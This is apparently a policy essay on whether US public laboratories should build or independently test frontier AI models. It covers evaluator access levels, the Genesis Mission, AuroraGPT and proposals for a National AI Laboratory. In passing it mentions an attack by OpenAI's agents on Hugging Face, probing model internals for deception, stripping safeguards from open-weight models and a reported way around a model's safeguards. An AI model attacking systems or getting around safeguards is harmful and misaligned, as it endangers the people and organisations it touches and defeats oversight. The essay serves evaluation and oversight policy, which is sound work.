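The government monopoly was also short. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how companies complained in 1953 that secrecy was blocking commercial progress, while officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first. In 1954 Congress opened up the technical data and let companies own reactors. Ten years later it stopped requiring the government to own all nuclear material, but kept the material under government regulation, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

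The laboratories have outlived the government's monopoly by decades, so a public laboratory can evidently do without one. But the government kept strong control over the companies through licensing. A power company had to submit a safety analysis before it could build a reactor, and the commission checked the finished plant before the company could load fuel, so a company that refused to share its data could not get a reactor. American AI companies need no such license, which may be a more important difference from atomic energy than who owns the models.

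### Five differences between the two fields

| | Atomic energy, 1946–54 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the fissionable material and the plants that made it | Companies own the leading models and most of the computers |
| Secrecy | The commission decided what people could publish | Companies decide most of what outsiders learn |
| Customers | The government was the only buyer of weapons | Businesses, governments and the public |
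| Spending | Almost entirely federal | Mostly private |
| Speed | The president set the amount of material to produce each year | Rival companies replace their best models within months |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Congress gave the Department of Energy's Office of Science $8.25 billion for fiscal 2026 (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* gives $8.4 billion because it includes money moved from infrastructure programs. At the $828 billion rate, the five companies would spend the equivalent of the office's yearly budget in less than four days, and CAISI's $10 million in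 about six minutes.

That comparison is somewhat unfair. The $828 billion is an upper limit, and it probably includes Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. The companies may not be able to sustain that spending, since four of the five spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than they generated in cash from operations. An evaluator does not need to match them, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but a public body that wanted to build frontier models would have a much harder time.

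Small sums can buy useful research. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power and data. The program still supported more than 600 research and education projects in a two-year pilot.

The government has added its own secrecy to that of the companies. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI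 Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what the companies have agreed to show officials.

### What an evaluator learns at each level of access

An evaluator with only public access tests the same product as any customer, after its release. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Usage limits may also prevent the evaluator from running enough tests to get a reliable result.

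A company can voluntarily offer more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the possibilities into three levels:

- **Black-box access.** The evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers before release. The company may also supply a version without the training that makes it refuse, which would help to settle the question about nerve agents.
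- **Grey-box access.** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and can train it further on new examples.
- **White-box access.** The evaluator can see and change all of the model's internal calculations, and can look there for signs of deception that do not appear in its answers.

The probabilities are useful for finding rare behavior. Suppose Model K gives a particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who knows which instruction to look for can use the probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give it, even if it never appears in testing.

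None of these levels includes the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to source code, training data and internal test results as a separate category, and notes that developers still decide what outsiders get. When METR tested one OpenAI model, OpenAI said that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR could not verify this.

The length of outside testers' access matters as much as its depth. Testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only the tests they already have. Longer access has a drawback too, because the company may change the model before releasing it.

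Companies have legitimate reasons to limit an outside evaluator's access. The evaluator could leak details of a model or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A company can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model on its own servers. The rules for FFRDCs would help with the transfer of know-how, since they already forbid a center from using privileged information to compete with private firms.

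A legal right of entry would let the evaluator decide what to ask for. The evaluator could demand an earlier version of Model K or the results of a failed safety test, and arrive before the company had prepared a presentation. The Atomic Energy Commission had this power over its contractors, whose contracts had to allow frequent inspections. Existing law could give the government some of this power. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Officials would get answers but no way to check them. Several bills in Congress would go further.

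Even with a right of entry, an evaluator would still need skilled staff and some cooperation from the company, which could obey the law by handing over thousands of files without explaining any of them. A right of entry also would not make anyone act on the findings. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies currently have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### When access stops

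The White House showed how fragile UK AISI's voluntary access is in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models yet. Officials wanted time to make American systems secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies." Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

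The administration then reversed itself and again allowed companies to share models with the British before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report of October 11. The first reports and the second were 16 days apart. Outside testers often get only a week with a new model, so an evaluator could easily miss an entire release in that time.

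UK AISI had money, skilled staff and good relations with the companies, and it still lost access because a foreign government objected. If the break had lasted, the institute could have tested the companies' models after release, like everyone else, and would have kept its earlier results and experience. It could also have told the public which models it had not seen before release.

An American evaluator would have more leverage, because its government can restrict what the companies sell, as it did with Anthropic's Fable. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the warning reportedly came from Amazon's cloud division, which told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify the restrictions. The government had no trusted public body to settle this technical dispute between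 the two companies.

### Public laboratories that worked beside industry

Aviation is the best counterexample to the objection. Companies designed, built and sold aircraft, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research agency founded in 1915, helped them from its laboratory in Virginia. NACA had wind tunnels that few manufacturers in the 1920s could afford. One used compressed air to make a small model behave more like a full-size aircraft. Another was big enough to hold a real fuselage with its engine running.

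Engineers used the larger tunnel to design a streamlined cover for air-cooled engines, which raised the top speed of one Lockheed aircraft from 157 to 177 miles per hour. NACA published its results, so every manufacturer could use them. Companies wanted what NACA offered, so it did not need a right to inspect the industry, which it did not own. The Commerce Department was responsible for certifying aircraft from 1926, so manufacturers did not have to worry about losing a license over a bad result in the tunnel.

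The closest equivalent in AI may be a test facility that companies would find hard to build themselves, such as a simulated network for cyberattacks or a set of secret questions about real weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their models, presumably because fixing them improves the product. But a company that dislikes a public evaluator's tests can hire a private evaluator or do the work itself, while NACA's customers had fewer alternatives. NACA also had a large failure when it concentrated on improving propeller aircraft while British and German engineers developed the jet engine. A public AI laboratory that mainly answers industry's current questions could miss something equally important.

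AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee, and supplied managers and manufacturing methods that the government did not have. The government supplied the secret designs and the nuclear material. When AT&T left, another company took over the contract and most of the staff stayed, so by then the laboratory had its own expertise.

An AI evaluator could borrow experienced managers in the same way, but not from a company whose models it would test. A cybersecurity firm that doesn't develop frontier models would be a closer match for AT&T, though it would know less about training them.

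Supercomputers are a third case, in which the laboratories are customers of the private companies that build the machines. The laboratories have offered these companies early orders for designs that few other buyers wanted yet, and help from scientists who can diagnose problems. In November 2025 the Department of Energy owned the three fastest computers on the TOP500, a public ranking. But AI companies mostly do not enter their machines, and the ranking measures speed at a kind of high-precision arithmetic that AI training seldom needs.

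The laboratories have also lost much of their influence as buyers. The Office of Science's entire computing research program received $1.12 billion for fiscal 2026, and Amazon's capital spending exceeds that every two days. A chipmaker has little reason to redesign its products for a public AI laboratory. Companies still come to the laboratories for equipment they lack, including X-ray sources as well as computers. More than 40 of the Fortune 500 use this equipment, according to the House Science Committee.

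The history of nuclear power shows the risk of having one agency both help an industry and regulate it. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission offered to do reactor research for private builders in its national laboratories and to lend them fuel free for seven years. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants. But the commission also licensed the plants, and it granted a construction permit for an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite the reservations of its own outside safety experts. Walker and Wellock conclude that its eagerness to promote the industry gradually damaged its credibility on safety. A laboratory that helps AI companies improve their models would risk similar damage if it also had to decide which models they could release.

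### How much an evaluator can do with open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a public body can get white-box access to one without the company's permission. Researchers can look inside the model, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Companies cannot take back a model they have released, although they could stop publishing new ones.

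The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months in early 2026. The gap could be larger or smaller for a particular skill, such as hacking.

Working with models a few months old probably makes little difference to research on how models work. A method for detecting deception would still be worth developing on an older model, as long as researchers could later try it on a newer one. Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake, because criminals can download them and remove the safeguards.

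Open-weight models are a poor substitute when the question is whether to release a particular closed model. If Model K appeared in June, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills might not arrive until December or January, when people would already have been using Model K for half a year. Even if the open-weight model matched Model K's abilities exactly, testing it would not reveal Model K's own faults, because a different company trained it on different data. An evaluator without permission could therefore do much of the research well, but would test late and often on the wrong model.

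### The arguments for and against nationalization

The government could restore some of the conditions of 1946 by taking over the AI companies. A public evaluator could then examine any model at any stage of training, and officials could slow development or keep a dangerous model secret. The Cairo Review lists developments that might lead to a takeover, including a model with alarming cyber or biological abilities, heavy military dependence on private models, or a breakthrough in China. It expects a more gradual change, in which the companies stay private but take on increasing obligations to the state, much as defense contractors do. Trump has also shown interest in public ownership of shares in the leading companies.

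The main argument against a takeover is that the government might get the buildings and lose the expertise. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove some of its model's refusals. A few senior researchers resign, the remaining teams slow down, investors become nervous, and the government ends up rescuing and controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals. The scenario is invented, and jhallard may sympathize with former colleagues. But jhallard also cites the real case of Meta, which hired leading researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026.

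Contractor operation might reduce this danger. The government could in principle own an AI company's models and computers and leave the staff with a private employer, as it did with the atomic scientists in 1947. The staff might still leave, since many could earn as much elsewhere or afford not to work at all.

A takeover would also cost far more than it did in 1946, when the government already owned most of what it needed because of the war. The five companies' capital spending this year is not far below the defense budget of roughly $1 trillion, and their owners would expect compensation for much more than one year's buildings and chips. The government could not take over foreign companies or recall open-weight models already downloaded. If it owned the frontier models, a public evaluator would be judging its own government's product, as the weapons laboratories do. A license like the one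 Congress created for reactors in 1954 would give an evaluator access to the companies' data without a takeover, though the companies would stay in charge of what they build.

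## Trials under way: national laboratories building AI models and using company models

The national laboratories have started building AI models and using company models, although who should own the leading models is still unsettled. Argonne has trained a small language model on its own machines, and a startup is training a larger one with the Department of Energy. Scientists at many laboratories use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. These trials are better evidence than any historical comparison on whether a public body should build models itself.

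### AuroraGPT

AuroraGPT is a series of language models for science that Argonne trains on its Aurora supercomputer and an older machine. Argonne pays for the work from its laboratory-directed research fund, so it could begin without waiting for a new federal program.

In the talk *AuroraGPT*, Thakur (2025), one of the project's leaders, said the long-term goal is a model that can reason about science and produce new insights. The team also wanted to learn how to train large models and to find out whether scientific papers and data improve a model already trained on ordinary web text.

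Much of the work went into the training data. The team wanted to use about 100 million papers, many of them PDFs with formulas and figures that are hard for software to read. It wrote a program that estimates how difficult each document is and then chooses a reading method that uses more or less computing power. Another program removes near-copies, because a model tends to memorize passages it meets repeatedly. When the team used a fixed template to turn entries from scientific databases into text, the results were also so repetitive that a model would memorize them. The team had language models write the descriptions instead, but these models skipped parts of an entry unless instructed to use all of it.

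By September 2025 Argonne was offering its researchers several versions of AuroraGPT. The only size listed was 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team planned to move on to 70 billion, and Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes a pilot project with models that could reach 400 billion parameters or more. Thakur reported no test scores for AuroraGPT in the talk, so we can't tell from it whether the scientific papers had helped.

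Argonne had achieved more with its service for running models, which had answered over 8.7 million requests and offered about 30 models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, an open-weight model from OpenAI and several from the Chinese company Alibaba. Argonne's scientists could therefore choose a Chinese model over their own laboratory's, and it would be useful to know how often they did.

### The size of the training run

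A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to run the model forward and predict what comes next. It uses about four more per parameter to work backward through the model and find how to adjust each parameter. If Argonne trained the 7-billion-parameter model once on all 2 trillion tokens of its general text, the estimated total is 8.4 × 10²² operations.

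Aurora can do about 10¹⁸ operations a second. The table shows how long several training runs would take at that speed if nobody else used the machine.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Time at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 23 hours |
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 73 days |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
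| Largest company runs of 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Roughly 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 years |

The last row is a rough estimate by outsiders, because the leading companies no longer publish these figures, and the best models of 2026 have probably used more. The times are also rough, because Aurora is faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses, but thousands of processors working on one model spend much of their time waiting for each other. These corrections matter little compared with the gap of about 6,000 times between AuroraGPT and the largest company runs.

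Apertus shows that a public institution can train a larger model than AuroraGPT. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center trained it on a public machine and released it in September 2025. Training took about 75 times as much computing as AuroraGPT. The largest company runs that year took about 80 times as much computing as Apertus, so even a determined public effort with a good supercomputer was still far from the frontier.

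### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director.

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes two main technical projects. The American Science Cloud will connect the laboratories' computers, data and instruments so that researchers can use them together. The Transformational AI Models Consortium has teams writing shared software for preparing data, testing models and running AI agents. One team works on AI systems that improve themselves, so a public laboratory can add to the risks an evaluator is supposed to watch.

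In March 2026 the department announced a $293 million competition for research teams. A small award pays $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. After about six months, the department checks whether AI has measurably improved the research and decides whether the team may apply for $6 million to $15 million over three years. Starting with small awards is a sensible way to test an uncertain idea because it limits the money lost if a project fails.

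By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Twelve new large awards totaled $159 million. In one, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer copy of its planned fusion device. In another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size and use it to train models.

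Large teams had to include a company. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reported that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Companies set the prices of their own credits, so these promises may cost them much less than the announced value. The donated tools and credits also encourage scientists to build their work around the donors' products.

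Federal money has been harder to get. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but both houses of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. In early December the department was still running on a temporary budget due to expire on December 11.

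Critics also question how much of the money is new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who left a national laboratory for Microsoft, thinks the department took the $293 million from its offices' existing research budgets, labeled it Genesis and made researchers compete to get it back. About 30 percent of an earlier $320 million package was for a long-running scientific computing program ($79 million) and an existing fusion facility ($16 million).

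Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Gil and the critics could both be partly right. Renaming a fusion grant takes nothing from fusion scientists, but if a chemistry office gives up money and can win it back only for AI projects, chemists who don't need AI lose out. Lockwood presents the account of the $293 million as an understanding, not a documented fact. Comparing each office's 2025 and 2026 grants for work without AI would largely settle whether the mission is diverting money from other research.

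How the mission is funded affects how long it will last. Most of the laboratories' older programs have supporters among the scientists who use them. A program paid for out of those scientists' budgets would start with opponents inside the laboratories.

### Genesis-Science-1

The Department of Energy (2026) announced on August 7 that it would produce a series of open-weight models for science. The startup Arcee AI is leading development of the first, Genesis-Science-1. The division of work in the table comes from Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

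| Task | Arcee | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Finds and secures it | No stated role, though infrastructure providers may offer more |
| Training data | Selects and prepares it | Supply reviewed papers, code, data and records of past work |
| Training | Does all of it | None |
| Evaluation | Runs it | Design the tests and judge whether the results are sound |
| Release | Publishes the model | Review their own material before it enters the program |

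The laboratories are therefore acting as expert customers. The department has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, yet it left Arcee to find the computing power. One reason could be that existing users need the machines. Another could be that the machines' design suits scientific simulation better than AI training. Either would make the laboratories' supercomputers less likely to produce a frontier model.

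Most of what is new is in the practice tasks. Arcee will train the model in what it calls workbenches, which are copies of situations a scientist may face, such as inheriting a 30-year-old program in Fortran (an early programming language), a half-finished simulation and contradictory records. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the model must carry a piece of research from plan to report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails and leave a record another researcher can check. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

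Neither Arcee nor the department has said how large the planned model will be. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The usual formula for estimating training compute should count only the parameters in use, because the total would overstate the computing needed.

A Department of Energy (2026) notice on the department's contribution website set a tight schedule for the first round, with offers of data due by August 14 and delivery by August 28. The department expected to open further rounds every three months. In September the website listed Arcee as the only partner, and Arcee does not appear to have released the model by early December.

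### Company models in the laboratories

On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried the best models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 of their own research problems and judged over 15,000 answers. OpenAI staff were present. One physicist at Brookhaven used an OpenAI model to help derive a new equation about interacting particles in a lattice, though the physicist said the model's answers contained "quite a few errors".

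Thakur said one of the day's goals was to help the companies improve their models. The experts' judgments on 15,000 answers are valuable training material, and some of the experts work on subjects that few people outside the laboratories understand. In return, the laboratories could reasonably ask for more than a day's access, such as a right to keep using a particular version of a model.

Company models have since become part of the official plan. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* says the mission's agents run on the best reasoning models from American industry. Laboratory teams add specialized models for subjects such as materials and fusion. Meta has also described how its models support a project at Lawrence Berkeley.

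Another agreement is with Reflection AI, a startup that makes open-weight models. Reflection supplies models that the laboratories can change, and it uses the department's computers. When the partnership became public in May 2026, the company had not yet released a frontier open-weight model. In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, compared science on a closed model to rocket science without being allowed to take the engine apart. His argument is too strong, since the Brookhaven physicist did useful science with a closed model, but it applies much better to experiments that someone must repeat exactly in ten years.

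### The argument for publicly built models

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the government to own data centers, train its own models and hire the people to do it. They also want to regulate private AI companies somewhat like railroads or electric utilities. They considered earlier Department of Energy plans too small and too dependent on companies. Genesis-Science-1 hardly meets their standard for a public model, since a company is training it.

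Their most important argument is for independence, because a company that is the only supplier to the military or a power grid can raise its prices or refuse service over a political disagreement. They cite Starlink, the satellite network that Elon Musk acknowledged withholding from a Ukrainian attack.

They also expect companies to neglect work that makes no money. Technology companies have put far more effort into choosing which videos and advertisements people see than into improving veterans' benefits. A public model could help with poverty or disease without having to earn a return.

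The government can gain bargaining power from having its own model even if it doesn't use that model for everything. A company that knows the government could do a job itself has a reason to charge less and deliver on time. Staff who have trained models would also be better at judging what companies offer.

This last point is a good defense of AuroraGPT, even if nobody prefers it to Llama, because a team that has watched a training run fail can ask a supplier much better questions. But a laboratory can credibly threaten to do without suppliers only if the public model is good enough for the job. AuroraGPT is probably too small for that, except on narrow tasks.

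Sitaraman and Pascal's safety argument is weaker. They think public employees should be the first to encounter the most dangerous models, preferably in a classified facility. The government would have to build such models before the companies do or get early access to the companies' models, and with early access it would not need to build a rival.

### Lockwood's critique

*A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) goes through Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line, objecting mainly that the government cannot simply hire the people it needs. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff," but companies pay several times as much, and Lockwood adds that ambitious people dislike slow decisions and colleagues who face no consequences for poor work. Lockwood also thinks a public effort meant to complement the companies would be hard to distinguish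 from one that competed with them badly.

Lockwood also thinks the paper overlooks how much the laboratories already do through contractors and computer companies. Much of the software used to train AI is free for anyone to use and improve. The government could take part in this work without owning every part of it.

Unreliable budgets are another problem. When Congress failed to pass a budget during Lockwood's time at a laboratory, the contractor kept paying salaries until politicians reached a deal. A contractor could do the same for an AI team, at least for a few weeks. But a data center left idle during a budget gap would lose value every day while competitors kept working.

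Lockwood proposed a test in which one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, at a government laboratory, would train a trillion-parameter model until further training barely improved it. Laboratories had published papers after training such models for only a few steps, which shows that the software runs but not that the machine and staff can keep it running for months. Lockwood expected the test to be "eye-opening" for the government.

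Apertus is a partial answer, since a Swiss public center completed a long training run on one of the leading supercomputers. But its largest version has 70 billion parameters, not the trillion Lockwood asked for, and no American laboratory has completed a similar run. Developers have learned to get more from each parameter, so a smaller, properly trained model would now be a fairer test than a trillion-parameter one. Keeping a large run going for several months would still show whether a laboratory has the necessary skills.

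Sitaraman and Pascal's paper has a section answering critics who feared that regulation would help China overtake American companies, but it does not explain how the government would hire the staff. A later study by Sitaraman and a colleague, described in Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, compares public AI programs in nine countries and does not reply to Lockwood either. One of its four categories, outsourced provision, seems to fit Genesis-Science-1.

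Both sides' interests and experience could influence their views. Lockwood had seen both kinds of employer but worked for a large AI supplier when writing, while Pascal had spent years in the White House. Lockwood has the better evidence on hiring, but events have made Sitaraman and Pascal's worry about dependence look more reasonable than it did in 2024.

### Frontier, scientific and adapted models

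Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which kind of model someone wants a laboratory to build.

| Approach | Example | What the laboratory must supply | What happens if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a general frontier model | None at a US laboratory | Enormous computing and scarce training experts | No model supplier, but chips still come from companies |
| Train a specialized scientific model | A model of fusion experiments | Its own data and scientists, with moderate computing | The laboratory keeps the model |
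| Adapt an open-weight model | Changes to a Llama or Reflection model | Data, tests and some training staff | The laboratory keeps its version but gets no better one |
| Use a closed company model | Agents running on an OpenAI or Anthropic model | Tasks, tools and permission rules | The agents may stop working |

Genesis-Science-1 sits between a general model and a specialized one, because Arcee is training it broadly but for scientific work.

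The case for specialized models is strong. A physicist's simulation may take a week to run, while a model trained on thousands of past runs might predict the result in seconds. Companies have little reason to build such a model for one fusion device, and they don't have the data. Even Lockwood's working notes, *government's role in AI*, list AI for science among the areas where government has a special interest, along with safety and security.

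It is less obvious that a language model needs special scientific training. Thakur's talk described a test of 4,425 astronomy questions that a Google model wrote from 885 review articles. An Anthropic model did best, and Meta's free Llama 3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, though none of the three was an astronomy model. Recalling facts from articles is easier than doing research, but the result suggests a laboratory should try an existing model before paying to train another.

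The case for a public frontier model is the weakest of these, because the model would need the staff and computing that public bodies find hardest to get, and it could be out of date within months. Schneier suggests in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if investors abandoned those companies, the government could take over their research and manage it like a national laboratory. The government would then start with an experienced team, but it would have to persuade the team to stay.

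### Dependence, secrecy and falling behind

Private shipyards build the Navy's ships and private companies design most of its weapons, although a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and should treat AI the same way. The government keeps control by owning the finished ships, setting the requirements and employing people who can inspect the work. An open-weight model gives a laboratory a similar kind of control, because the laboratory can keep running the model even if the supplier closes or quarrels with the government.

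Lockwood asked in 2024 when a large technology company had ever withheld an important service from the US government over politics. By 2026 the government itself had caused disruption by restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A laboratory that had built its agents on the model that went offline would have needed a replacement quickly. Public ownership might not have prevented this, because the same officials could have switched off a public model. Laboratories would have been less likely to lose access to a model if several of them had downloaded copies.

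Open weights have limits too. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that AI models, unlike ordinary free software, need costly computing and energy to be useful. A laboratory that owns a copy of a model can still depend on Nvidia for chips, and it depends on someone else to make the next model.

CSIS expects closer work with AI companies to strengthen defense research, but these partnerships also create security risks that open weights only partly reduce. A scientist's questions to an outside model can reveal what a weapons laboratory is working on, even if no single question contains anything secret. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own machines prevents that leak but does not protect against a fault or hidden behavior in the model itself. If all 17 laboratories rely on the same model, a single flaw could affect all of them.

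Sitaraman and Pascal think the government is generally better at guarding dangerous things. Lockwood replies that AI companies protect their models at least as well as classified data centers. The Y-12 break-in counts against the first claim, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face counts against the second. Limiting what any model can reach is the more useful precaution. The plan for Genesis-Science-1 does this by keeping the model's tools in closed environments and denying it general access to the department's systems.

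Refusing company models would also slow scientists down. If a closed model can repair an old simulation code in an afternoon and the laboratory's own model cannot, scientists lose weeks of work to preserve their independence. For most unclassified research, the independence isn't worth the delay. The delay is more acceptable when someone must reproduce a result years later, or when the questions themselves are secret.

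A laboratory can reduce its dependence on AI companies without giving up the best models. It could design its agents to work with at least two suppliers and keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. It should also run the same test tasks on the backup every few months, because an untested backup may fail when needed. This would cost far less than training a frontier model, and the mission's consortium already has teams working on shared software and evaluation.

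### How Genesis-Science-1 could change the argument

A useful test would compare Genesis-Science-1 with an ordinary open-weight model of similar size and with the best closed model. All three should get the same tools, time and budget. The tasks should come from laboratories that gave Arcee no training material, since models tend to do well on problems that resemble their training data.

In an invented example, scientists set 200 such tasks. The ordinary open model completes 90, Genesis-Science-1 completes 120 and the best closed model completes 130. The 30-task gap between the open model and Genesis-Science-1 is unlikely to be luck, so the laboratories' material has probably made a real difference. The 10-task gap between Genesis-Science-1 and the closed model could easily be chance. Many laboratories would then have good reason to prefer Genesis-Science-1, because they can keep it.

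If Genesis-Science-1 completed only 92, the special training would have added almost nothing, and the laboratories could save money by using existing open models. If it completed 120 but the closed model completed 180, Lockwood's warning about competing badly would look right even in the laboratories' own subject.

A success would only partly support Sitaraman and Pascal. It would show that laboratory data and expert judgment are very valuable, which would strengthen the government's position in negotiations with any supplier. But Arcee would have secured the computing and done the training, so the result would fit Lockwood's preference for partnership at least as well. The case for a public builder would be stronger if laboratory staff could train a better version after Arcee had left.

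Scientists' choice of model may be more informative than the scores. Companies are giving the mission hundreds of millions of dollars in credits, so many researchers will have closed models at little or no cost. If they still choose Genesis-Science-1 a year after its release, it must offer something they value. If they use it only when security rules forbid the alternatives, the department may need a secure backup more than a new series of models.

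## Proposals compared with the record

No national laboratory is close to building a frontier model, and most proposals for a public AI institution are about testing AI companies' models. They range from a new contractor-run laboratory to a plan for companies to hire their own auditors. Some need only money and an agency's decision, while others need an act of Congress. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

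### A National AI Laboratory under Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor an FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. A university or nonprofit would run it, possibly one that specializes in measuring AI. METR would fit that description, though its staff would still have social ties to AI companies.

The small version, a testbed, would have dozens of researchers and support staff. It would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as NIST's cybersecurity center. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

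That comes to $186,000 per employee, including offices and computers. The Federation estimates that an AI company pays a new PhD about twice as much. Either most of the staff would be people AI companies are not competing to hire, or the laboratory would cost much more than $130 million.

Commerce would not need a new law, but it would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, submit the plan to the White House's procurement policy office and sign a sponsoring agreement. The Federation argues that no existing center meets the need because the Software Engineering Institute works on defense, NIST's current center works on security, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI for scientific discovery.

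The Federation relies on CAISI to judge the laboratory's work for Commerce. The plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House makes this a weaker solution.

The laboratory could not compel a company to hand over a model. The Federation expects it to work closely with companies and to do much of its testing on models others have already trained. Its researchers could publish, which the Federation hopes will attract people who would not join the civil service. But federal agencies would request the work and Commerce would approve it, so a secretary who feared an embarrassing result could decline to order the test.

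The laboratory would also have to look for dangers in American models while helping to sell them abroad. A similar combination of duties damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility on safety. The Federation treats the two jobs as complementary, arguing that foreign customers are more likely to adopt reliably tested models. That is reasonable, but it works only if the laboratory sometimes publishes unfavorable findings about American models, and the department's export officials would have reason to object.

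### Seventeen months at METR's doubling time

Setting up an FFRDC is slow. The Federation says it typically takes 12 to 18 months. NIST gave notice of its cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. The Department of Homeland Security announced a new center in April 2008 and chose an operator in 2009.

AI could change a great deal in that time. To measure progress, METR finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts. That length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself may need only minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

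In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, they would double about 4.7 times in the 17 months between the first notice and the contract, and the best models would then be handling tasks about 26 times as long.

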